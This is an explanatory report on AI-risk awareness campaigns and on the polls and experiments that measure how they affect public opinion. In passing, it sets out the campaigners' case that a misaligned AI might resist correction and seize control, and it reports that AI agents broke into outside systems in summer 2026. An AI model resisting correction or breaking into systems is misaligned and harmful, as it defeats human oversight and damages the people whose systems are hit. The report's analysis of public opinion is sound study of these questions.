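# Public awareness campaigns about advanced AI risk and their effects on public understanding

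## What are AI risk awareness campaigns, and what do they ask of people?

An AI risk awareness campaign is an effort to make the public know, and care, that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Researchers had discussed that possibility for decades, mostly among themselves, but campaigning aimed at the public took off in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Campaigners now include research charities, protest groups, authors, video makers, and current and former staff of the AI companies. Nearly all of them issue a call to action, asking people to, for example, share the message, sign a statement, march or write to a politician.

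Campaigners warn that several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at virtually all intellectual tasks. They say that engineers train such systems on huge amounts of data rather than writing them line by line, and that nobody can yet reliably tell what aims a trained system has or guarantee that it will keep to the ones its makers intended. In their view, a system much more capable than people, with the wrong aims, might resist correction and take control of whatever it needed, and people might not get a second attempt. Campaigners call this an existential risk, a term that covers human extinction and any similarly permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Some think extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, while others put the chance nearer one in ten. Many also warn of lost jobs, misuse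 and the concentration of power.

### The main forms

Open letters came first. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works against large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", with a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety rules. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, but no pause followed. The signers had different concerns. Elon Musk cited existential risk, while the psychologist Gary Marcus said he had signed because of problems such as AI-generated propaganda. The letter covered both, with questions about propaganda, the automation of jobs and "loss of control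 of our civilization".

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that made no policy demand. Its signers agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wanted to reach other experts as much as the public. They wrote in the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to "create common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. A forum post announcing the statement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject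 further into the Overton window, the range of ideas considered respectable in public debate.

The next big statement made a demand and drew a much more varied group of signers. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that on 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signers would lift the ban only with "broad scientific consensus" that development could go ahead safely and controllably, and with "strong public buy-in". Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) listed evangelical leaders, a papal adviser, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice among the signers. Almost 65,000 people had signed within weeks. In March 2026 the institute organised a broader declaration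 on keeping humans in charge of AI, which had more than a million signatures by that September.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* of November 2026 had a narrower target. It said that one company, Anthropic, warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement on 18 November, the day before the company's shares went on public sale. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories in *AISN #86*. They came from across the movement and included leaders of the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), PauseAI, ControlAI and the newer group Irreplaceable. Guillaume Verdon, best known online for arguing that AI development should speed up, also signed. A signature is therefore better evidence of someone's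 view of Anthropic than of their view of existential risk.

Books and scenarios make the argument at greater length. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller, according to its website. The book argues for the claim in its title, which Yudkowsky and Soares insist they mean literally. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, is a story, told in stages, of how AI might develop over the next few years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it and invited readers to "debate and counter this scenario". It offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, according to the project's follow-up post, *AI 2027: Media,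 Reactions, Criticism*.

The Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short dramatic film about autonomous weapons, in 2017, before the present wave of campaigns. Much of the current output comes from independent YouTube channels, and the larger organisations share it with their followers. Individuals can also reach large audiences without an organisation, as the entrepreneur Matt Shumer did with an essay in February 2026 and Jacob Coxon did that September with a thread about his resignation from Anthropic. Some groups also pay for publicity. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety rules across the United States, and industry-funded groups have paid for opposing messages.

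The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and a handful of members held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later its supporters demonstrated in thirteen countries. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that a PauseAI rally on 21 November 2026 drew about 1,000 people. Two weeks later, hundreds more marched through London with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The marchers' demands included an end to the rapid building of data centres, which is not directly about human extinction. Groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI, which lobbies for limits on superintelligence, also supply tools for writing to politicians. Typically a web form finds the visitor's representative and offers a draft message, so writing takes only a minute or two.

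### The parts of a call to action

Most calls to share or mobilise contain a claim, a deadline, a messenger, an emotional appeal and a requested action. Irreplaceable's web page calling for a national walkout on 20 October 2026 has all five. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions started the group that August to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to push for federal law.

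In *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, Irreplaceable writes, "The people building AI say it could kill us all." It also warns about stolen work, lost jobs, climate damage and surveillance, which gives readers who aren't moved by the risk of extinction other reasons to come. The deadline comes partly from the date of the walkout and partly from the race that companies are running "anyway", despite the danger. Researchers use the term "urgency framing" for presenting a risk as close in time and demanding action now.

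The organisers chose messengers with something to lose. Two senators appear, but most of the quotations come from current or former staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, including both chief executives. The only number comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic and personally estimates a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. The choice of quotations makes the campaign less accurate. For example, it quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying that AI could go very badly in two ways, but the quotation stops after the first, loss of control.

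The page appeals to both fear and anger. Like other fear appeals, it describes a threat to the audience, in this case one about as large as a threat can be. It also blames executives who are "betting that we stay quiet". It offers some hope by recalling 1982, when a million people filled Central Park to demand a nuclear freeze and, in the organisers' telling, "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This passage is meant to create efficacy, the belief that a proposed response would work and that one can carry it out. Two buttons follow, one to sign a demand and one to join the walkout.

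Campaigns ask for acts that take very different amounts of effort. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* asked newsletter readers to sign, "and please share!" MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) asked for more, including buying copies of the book, reviewing it, posting about it, making videos and starting a reading group. The request to buy was tactical, since first-week sales help decide which books count as bestsellers, and bestsellers get talked about.

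Getting people to march is harder, and organisers have handled this in opposite ways. On *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page of their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares ask people to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty. The pledge binds only if 100,000 others make it, because a small march "can send the wrong message". In May 2026 the page showed 1,056 pledges. Irreplaceable instead set a date for its walkout without requiring a minimum turnout. The walkout reached 50 US cities and college campuses, though KQED found only about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco.

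### Five things a campaign can change

Organisers can most easily count signatures, visitors and marchers, but these counts are weak evidence of what the public thinks or knows. It helps to separate five effects a campaign might have.

Suppose a group shows a frightening two-minute film to every adult in a town, and a pollster questions the residents a month before it and a month after. All the figures below are invented.

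| Effect | What it means | What the pollster records | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Having heard of the risk | Names AI, without prompting, as a possible threat to humanity | 5% | 20% |
| Concern | How worried people say they are when asked | Is "somewhat" or "very" worried that AI could cause a catastrophe | 40% | 55% |
| Understanding | Knowing what is claimed, why, on what evidence and with what doubt, and being no more confident than that knowledge supports | Can explain how developers might lose control, and what experts dispute | 8% | 8% |
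| Salience | How high the issue ranks among everything people think important | Puts AI among the country's three biggest problems | 2% | 2% |
| Action | Doing something in response | Has contacted a politician about AI in the past month | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The film's makers could truthfully report that awareness had quadrupled and that most of the town was now worried. The town's member of parliament would notice no change, because residents still vote on rents and hospitals and no more of them write letters about AI than before. Expressing concern takes little effort, because the pollster raises the subject and the respondent only has to agree that it sounds bad. Salience is a harder test, because AI has to displace another issue from the respondent's list of priorities.

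The five need not occur in the order of the table, either. A volunteer outside a supermarket can collect signatures, a form of action, from people who have never thought about the subject and will not think about it again. Understanding can also fall while concern rises, for instance if viewers leave the film certain of a date that the experts dispute.

Audiences can misunderstand even a careful message. JD Vance, the US vice president, mentioned in an interview that he had read *AI 2027*. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critical essay that quotes him, argues that readers have mostly taken the scenario as a warning about competition with China, although its authors were worried about unsafe AI. If that is right, the scenario reached the top of a government but lost much of its meaning. Organisers sometimes blur their own message too. The one-sentence statement of 2023 lists extinction risk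 from AI as a priority alongside nuclear war, without estimating the size of the risk. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made the stronger claim that the risk is "on Scale with Nuclear War".

### Two theories of change

Campaigners have two main theories of how a campaign works, and which of the five effects matters most depends on the theory. The first is that public pressure moves governments. If enough people worry about AI risk, rank it highly among political issues and show their concern publicly, politicians will find it riskier to ignore them than to regulate. A campaign based on this theory has to increase salience and action, but people need to understand only enough to know what to demand. Walkouts and mass petitions fit this approach well.

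The second theory is that an informed public makes better choices, as voters, workers, parents, investors and users of AI. On this theory, a campaign has to improve people's understanding, and it partly fails if it leaves someone frightened but wrong about the danger. The AI Futures Project's bounties for errors fit this approach. So does the demand for "strong public buy-in" in the superintelligence statement, if buy-in means more than a reflexive reaction.

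Many campaigners seek both understanding and pressure. On release day, MIRI said it believed that governments and others could seriously address the danger once enough people understood the situation, which makes understanding a way to create pressure. Campaigners also disagree about tone, as Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Incrementalists think that moderate language preserves their access to universities, companies and government. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious, focus-grouped messages and might rise up if someone made the case plainly. Alexander adds that each camp sincerely believes its own position and also thinks it makes for better publicity.

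The two theories lead to different placards. "AI could kill us all" is short enough to fit on one. "More than 10% within a decade, in one researcher's personal estimate" is closer to what Hubinger wrote, but would probably bring fewer people to a protest.

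## How has public opinion moved since 2022, and how much of it is due to campaigns?

Americans are far more likely to think of AI as a possible cause of human extinction than they were in 2022, and most now tell pollsters they are worried. The reasons for this shift are much harder to identify because the campaigns grew while AI models improved, more people used them and more people feared for their jobs. In the summer of 2026, AI agents also broke into outside computer systems in a series of widely reported incidents.

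Trend data are also limited, despite the number of polls. Our World in Data, a site that collects long-run statistics, points out that most surveys of attitudes to AI are run only once. To measure a change, a pollster has to ask the same kind of sample the same question at least twice.

### Naming AI without a prompt

*34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, has the best American record of unprompted awareness. The Observatory is a nonprofit that wants the public to know more about existential risk, so it has a stake in the result, but its method is simple and has stayed the same. It asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years, with the most probable first. Anyone who mentions AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware, but "technology" is too vague to count.

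| Wave | Named AI | Change since previous wave | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 points | 0.3 to 9.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 points | −2.5 to 8.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 points | 2.7 to 15.3 |
| August 2026 | 34% | +10 points | 2.8 to 17.2 |

The intervals in the last column assume 300 respondents per wave. The Observatory gives that number once, without saying whether it applies to every wave. Otto, who writes up the surveys, gave the same number in December 2025, when there had been one fewer wave, so 300 is almost certainly the number of respondents per wave rather than the total.

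Samples this small have a large margin of error. If each wave is a random sample of 300, a share *p* has a sampling variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/300. That is 0.24 × 0.76 / 300, or about 0.00061, for the earlier of the two most recent waves and 0.34 × 0.66 / 300, or about 0.00075, for the later one. The standard error of the difference is the square root of their sum, or about 3.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so the measured rise of 10 points is consistent with a true rise of anywhere from about 3 to 17.

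By the same arithmetic, the rise from 12% to 15% could be due to chance. The first rise, from 7% to 12%, is borderline, and rounding in the percentages could determine whether it is statistically significant. But the increase over the whole period is 27 points, give or take 6, which is far too large for sampling error to explain.

The Observatory also thinks that "the curve is steepening", though it calls this claim somewhat speculative. Awareness rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by 1.25 points a month after that. The difference between those rates has a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 1.9 points a month, so the rise may have accelerated, but there isn't enough survey data to be confident of it.

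The trend is more trustworthy than the 34% figure, which Otto does not consider very meaningful by itself. The Observatory finds its participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and Otto warns that some don't take every question seriously and some contradict themselves.

A sample weighted to resemble the US population gives a lower figure. For YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 US adult citizens chose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list in August 2025. Robots or AI were chosen by 16%, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change. Four months later, 24% of the Observatory's participants named AI without a list, which should be harder than choosing it from one. People who answer online questionnaires for money probably think about AI more than most. If Prolific's membership has changed since 2022, that could also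 account for some of the trend.

### When the pollster raises the subject

Prompted concern moved much less, at least until the summer of 2026. The most useful American series starts with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a question that ends "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned, and that November YouGov found 43% among 1,989 adults. *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, from the marketing site MarketingProfs, gives 36% for a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024. YouGov found 43% again in June 2025.

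Concern was no higher in mid-2025 than two years earlier, although campaigns had by then published the extinction statement and *AI 2027*. This is some evidence against a large and lasting effect on concern. It isn't conclusive, because growing familiarity with chatbots might have offset alarm caused by the campaigns. The series also has no data from before the campaigns, since YouGov first asked the question within two weeks of the pause letter.

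Broader feelings about AI also changed little. YouGov (2024) found that 54% of Americans felt cautious about AI and 49% felt concerned. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), based on a spring survey of 1,099 citizens, the figures were 54% and 47%.

Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organisation, has a longer-running series on whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were mainly concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then stayed within two points of that level and was 52% in June 2026. In a separate Pew series, the share who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

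Between April 2023 and December 2025, the Observatory's measure of awareness doubled, while concern stayed about the same. People who were already uneasy about AI may have learned to connect it with extinction, which would raise awareness without increasing the number of people who are worried.

In an older British series, YouGov asks people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. Only 5% picked robots or AI in 2016. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), the share rose by 10 points between February 2022 and a survey taken after the extinction statement of May 2023. ChatGPT also came out in that period, and YouGov mentions both events.

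The rise in Britain was limited. That autumn the government hosted an international summit on AI safety, and newspapers carried many warnings about the future of humanity. Yet in YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, only 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival, while half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. Both figures had barely changed since YouGov last asked.

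By September 2026 American pollsters were asking about AI catastrophe much more often. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll that the London firm Public First ran for Politico. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, covered one by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. CBS News published its own poll in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and the Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

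| Source | Sample and date (2026) | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Express Tribune, on the Politico poll | 2,064 US adults, 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Americans, published 18 September | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most are worried |
| Ortutay and Sanders, on the AP-NORC poll | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
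| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

Only the Politico and Quinnipiac questions are about human survival. The AP-NORC results would also include people who think AI is moving too fast for schools or lorry drivers. About eight in ten people in that poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but "human control" can mean many things besides preventing extinction.

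### Why prompted figures are so much higher

Quinnipiac asked its respondents about AI directly, while the Observatory's participants have to name it unprompted, so the 73% result in September and the 34% result in August do not mean that twice as many people became aware of the risk in a month.

People will agree that many things are threats once a pollster suggests them. When YouGov asked Americans in April 2023 how likely each of nine things was to wipe out humanity, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to do so, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion. When YouGov limited people to three causes in August 2025, 16% chose AI and 2% chose aliens. People could call all nine things likely in the first poll, but the limit in the second forced them to leave most causes out.

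The word "concerned" in YouGov's question is also ambiguous. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be concerned because it would be so terrible, while someone else might answer "not very concerned" because they think it improbable. Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is even easier to agree with, since something can potentially threaten humanity without being likely to harm it. Britons have given a similar answer to a similar question, with 75% of 1,287 UK adults telling YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity.

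Figures are much lower when pollsters ask how likely AI is to cause extinction within a set period than when they ask how concerned people are. YouGov's first poll, in April 2023, found that 46% of Americans were concerned about extinction from AI. Eleven days later, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults, partly to check YouGov's result. It estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years.

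Headlines also depend on which answers an editor adds together. Reporters got "about two-thirds" for the Politico poll by counting everyone who chose a moderate risk or worse. Only 37% chose "significant" or "almost certain". Futurism's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Its headline is much stronger than the poll answers.

The answer options also affect the results of policy questions. When Politico's pollsters offered a choice between pausing development and carrying on, 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four choices, including a slowdown, and 47% chose to slow down while only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. An organiser could quote either the 48% or the 30% as the demand for a halt.

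Differences like these can easily be mistaken for a trend. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) quotes a Yahoo News survey from October 2025, in which YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. In a poll of 3,008 voters that The Argument, a US magazine, ran around the start of June 2026, only about a quarter thought extinction from AI was likely. Politico's figure in September was 63%. Most of the movement between these three results probably comes from their different questions and samples, so they are weak evidence that belief in the danger fell by half over the winter and more than doubled over the summer.

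The Argument's poll also shows that voters can be concerned about AI without making it a priority. Only 6% of the same voters ranked it among their top two issues.

### What else could have changed people's minds

The Observatory guesses that the latest rise came from people responding to faster progress in AI and to what it calls the "rogue AI summer", along with the media attention that followed. It does not mention campaigns, even though it exists to raise awareness. Several other explanations fit the timing equally well.

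Daily use of AI is one possible explanation other than campaigns. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI could end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Someone who has watched a chatbot do part of their job may wonder about the next version without a campaign prompting them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) describes Americans using AI more while their views of it became more negative. The link could also run the other way, since people who find AI alarming or fascinating may be more inclined to try it. Frequent users may also read more news about it.

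Fear for jobs has grown too. Pew found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. CBS News (2026) found in May that most Americans, young and old, expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. In the UK, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects.

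Fears of unemployment and extinction seem to run together in practice, though a person can have one without the other. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders of the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, a 1984 film in which machines try to exterminate humanity. A pollster could not tell how much of his answer came from the film, the trucks or a recent warning.

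News coverage is harder to treat as a rival explanation, because most people hear about campaigns through the news. If a newspaper reports a protest and a reader starts to worry, both the campaign and the coverage played a part. But journalists also cover AI for many reasons unrelated to campaigns, and the same reader may have seen ten articles about new models or data centres that week.

The incidents of summer 2026 may well have caused the rise from 24% to 34%. AI agents broke into real systems, including those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which gave people something concrete to picture when a researcher asked about extinction. But in the eight months between the Observatory's two survey waves, companies also released better models, Matt Shumer's essay found a large audience, and the Future of Life Institute began its advertising campaign.

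The rise may not be divisible between the campaigns and the break-ins, because people may have needed both to change their minds. Campaigners had warned for years that AI agents might escape their makers' control. The break-ins gave people a reason to believe them, and the warnings may have led people to see the break-ins as a sign of worse to come rather than as ordinary computer crime.

### How to tell the causes apart

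To isolate the effect of an event, a pollster can ask the same question shortly before and shortly after it. Surveys six months apart also measure the effects of everything else that happened in between.

Another approach is to compare people who saw a message with people who did not. But people choose what they read, and those who follow AI researchers on social media were probably more worried to begin with. MarketingProfs reports that concern about extinction was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% overall. Learning about AI may have made people more concerned, or they may have learned about it because they were already concerned.

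Combining the two approaches works better. A pollster surveys the same people before and after the event, asks in the second survey whether they saw the message, and compares how much opinion changed among those who did and those who didn't. This accounts for any difference in how worried the two groups were at the start. It still can't rule out that people who saw the message also saw more news and other messages that week. Campaigners could address this by running advertisements in some randomly chosen towns first and in the others later.

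Even perfectly timed national polls can miss a campaign's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of adults see a message and that it makes concern 10 points more common among them. National concern then rises by 2 points, which in the United States means the campaign has changed the minds of millions of adults. But the difference between two polls of 2,000 people each, with about half of them concerned, has a margin of error of around 3 points, so the polls could easily miss the rise.

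### Polls on either side of 8 September 2026

Jacob Coxon posted his resignation thread on 8 September, and all four polls in the table above came out within the next month. Measuring the thread's effect would require earlier polls with the same questions, and there are none for the questions about survival. The 53% in the Yahoo survey and the 63% in Politico's come from polls taken 11 months apart, with different wording, answer options and samples.

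Quinnipiac asked one comparable question in both March and September, about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% of Americans expected more harm, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. Neither the summer's incidents nor the September warnings produced much net change in that judgement. But the question is about daily life, and a person could become more afraid of extinction while still finding a chatbot useful at work.

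YouGov's polling is more suggestive of a recent rise in concern. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* draws on a survey from 18–21 September. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023 but has barely changed among conservatives. In Britain, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of warnings. However, the comparison for American liberals spans three years, and worry about AI's "impact" can cover jobs as well as extinction.

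Surveys from earlier in 2026 don't provide the missing baseline. In February and March, YouGov found 41% of 2,177 Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but respondents could have had nuclear weapons in mind. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a better design because it surveyed a probability-based panel in two waves, using the same core questions. But the second wave ended on 19 July, before most of the summer's incidents became known and seven weeks before the thread.

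The thread's effect would have been hard to isolate even with perfect polls on 7 and 13 September. Futurism notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published a long essay that week calling on AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it. A respondent to the Politico poll may have been reacting to the thread, the essay, the agreement among three rival executives, or none of them.

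The published polls can't show whether, or how much, the September thread changed national opinion. The thread could not have caused the Observatory's 34%, because that survey took place in August. The jumps of 2022 and 2023 are also hard to attribute to any one event, because the release of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came within about six months of one another. Campaigns may well have contributed to the rise in awareness since then, but nobody has the data to determine whether they account for most of it or almost none.

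## Do warnings about AI change minds in experiments, and which risks persuade most?

National polls mix a campaign's effect with the effects of everything else that happened in the same months. Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning by showing it to people and measuring how it changes their answers to questions. So far, a few minutes of reading or watching has usually made people somewhat more worried about AI. There is much less agreement about which of AI's dangers a campaign should talk about, partly because the best-known test of that question compared messages only with one another.

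### What the two main designs can show

In a pre-post study, researchers question the same people before and after they see a message. This design is cheap and shows how many people changed their answers and in which direction, but not why. Suppose a woman puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, watches a video about it and then puts it at 15%. The video may have persuaded her, or the first question may have made her think about a subject she had never considered, in which case she might have raised her estimate even after an unrelated video.

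She may also have guessed what the researcher hoped to hear and answered accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Pre-post studies are especially prone to it because anyone who answers the same question before and after an alarming video can work out what the study is for. Some people instead repeat their first answer to look consistent, so a study can either overstate or understate the video's effect.

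A randomised survey experiment assigns people by chance to see different messages or none. With enough people, the groups are similar in age, politics and how much they already worried about AI. The estimated effect of a message is the average answer of those who saw it minus the average answer of those who didn't. News during the survey doesn't distort the comparison, since both groups were equally likely to hear it.

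Randomisation doesn't remove demand effects, because only the group that reads about killer machines can guess that the researcher is interested in them. A researcher can reduce the problem by returning weeks later with a survey that looks unrelated, or by asking for a small commitment, such as a signature on a real petition. Most of the results on AI come from opinions people gave straight after reading.

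### The Observatory's media tests

The Existential Risk Observatory, the nonprofit behind the awareness surveys, ran its first media tests in December 2022 and published the results in 2023. It recruited 500 American and Dutch residents and divided them among ten surveys of 50 people. Each survey used one news article or video about AI and extinction, with no comparison group. Before and after reading or watching it, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction and estimated the chance that AI would do so within a century.

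The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The Observatory also reported that awareness increased in 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item.

The Observatory's counting method makes the 40% figure hard to interpret. It counted participants as "more aware" if they named AI only the second time or moved it up the list, but put those who moved it down in the "no effect" group. A video that persuaded nobody would still appear to raise awareness in 10% of viewers if slightly careless answers led 10% to move AI up and 10% to move it down. The average estimate of extinction risk is more informative because decreases offset increases, but demand effects could still have inflated it.

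In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again 50 at a time. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 10-point scale that started at 0. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade more, because 52% of participants became more aware after an item from The Economist and only about 30% after items from Fox News. That is the widest gap among the seven items, and with 50 people in each survey its margin of error is about 19 points. The outlets also carried different material. The outlet's reputation can't explain why an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time raised the average extinction estimate by 11 points, while an article by Barten and Yampolskiy in the same magazine raised it by about 4.

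These tests were a reasonable start when hardly anyone had studied the subject. They showed that ordinary journalism can bring AI to mind as a cause of extinction, at least for a few minutes. Researchers still use the design when a comparison group would be hard to arrange, as in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at a Harvard book talk.

### Articles about benefits and risks

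Larger randomised experiments followed. In May 2024, researchers with funding from Georgia State University surveyed 3,165 American adults, all of whom read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, another read a parallel article on its risks, and a comparison group read nothing more. The article on risks covered everyday matters such as health care, surveillance and pupils who no longer learn to write.

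Participants answered on seven-point scales. Those who read the article on risks rated AI's likely effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life 0.80 points lower than people who read neither article. The article on benefits raised the same rating by only 0.40 points. Support for developing AI further fell by 0.67 points after the article on risks and rose by 0.24 points after the article on benefits.

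Views on policy moved less. Reading about the risks raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and agreement that scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI by 0.31 points. It also made people less confident that science solves more problems than it creates, an effect few campaigners would want.

These effects may be somewhat overstated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to read. That probably explains why 1,330 people remained in the comparison group and fewer than 900 in each of the others. The remaining readers were therefore more patient than the non-readers, and patient people may have had different views of AI to begin with. Comparing the two groups of readers largely avoids this problem. They ended up 1.2 points apart on AI's likely effects, which is a big difference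 for a 400-word article.

The length of the text probably mattered. The same researchers describe an earlier experiment that used a one-sentence warning mentioning "the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read it and 58% among people who read no message.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Some critics of the campaigns accept that extinction warnings work and object to them for that reason. They argue that people have limited attention, so a dramatic future danger will distract them from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography, and that this distraction would suit the companies responsible. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

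Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this distraction hypothesis in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, or to a control group that saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

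They also preregistered the studies, publishing their 69 hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Even if none of the 69 predicted effects existed, about three would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted p-values below correct for this.

| After extinction headlines, rating of... | Study | Scale | Change from control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
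| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. The headlines don't seem to have distracted people from AI's immediate harms, which would have lowered their ratings of those harms. Of the seven estimated effects on those ratings, six were positive, and one of the six was clearly larger than chance would explain.

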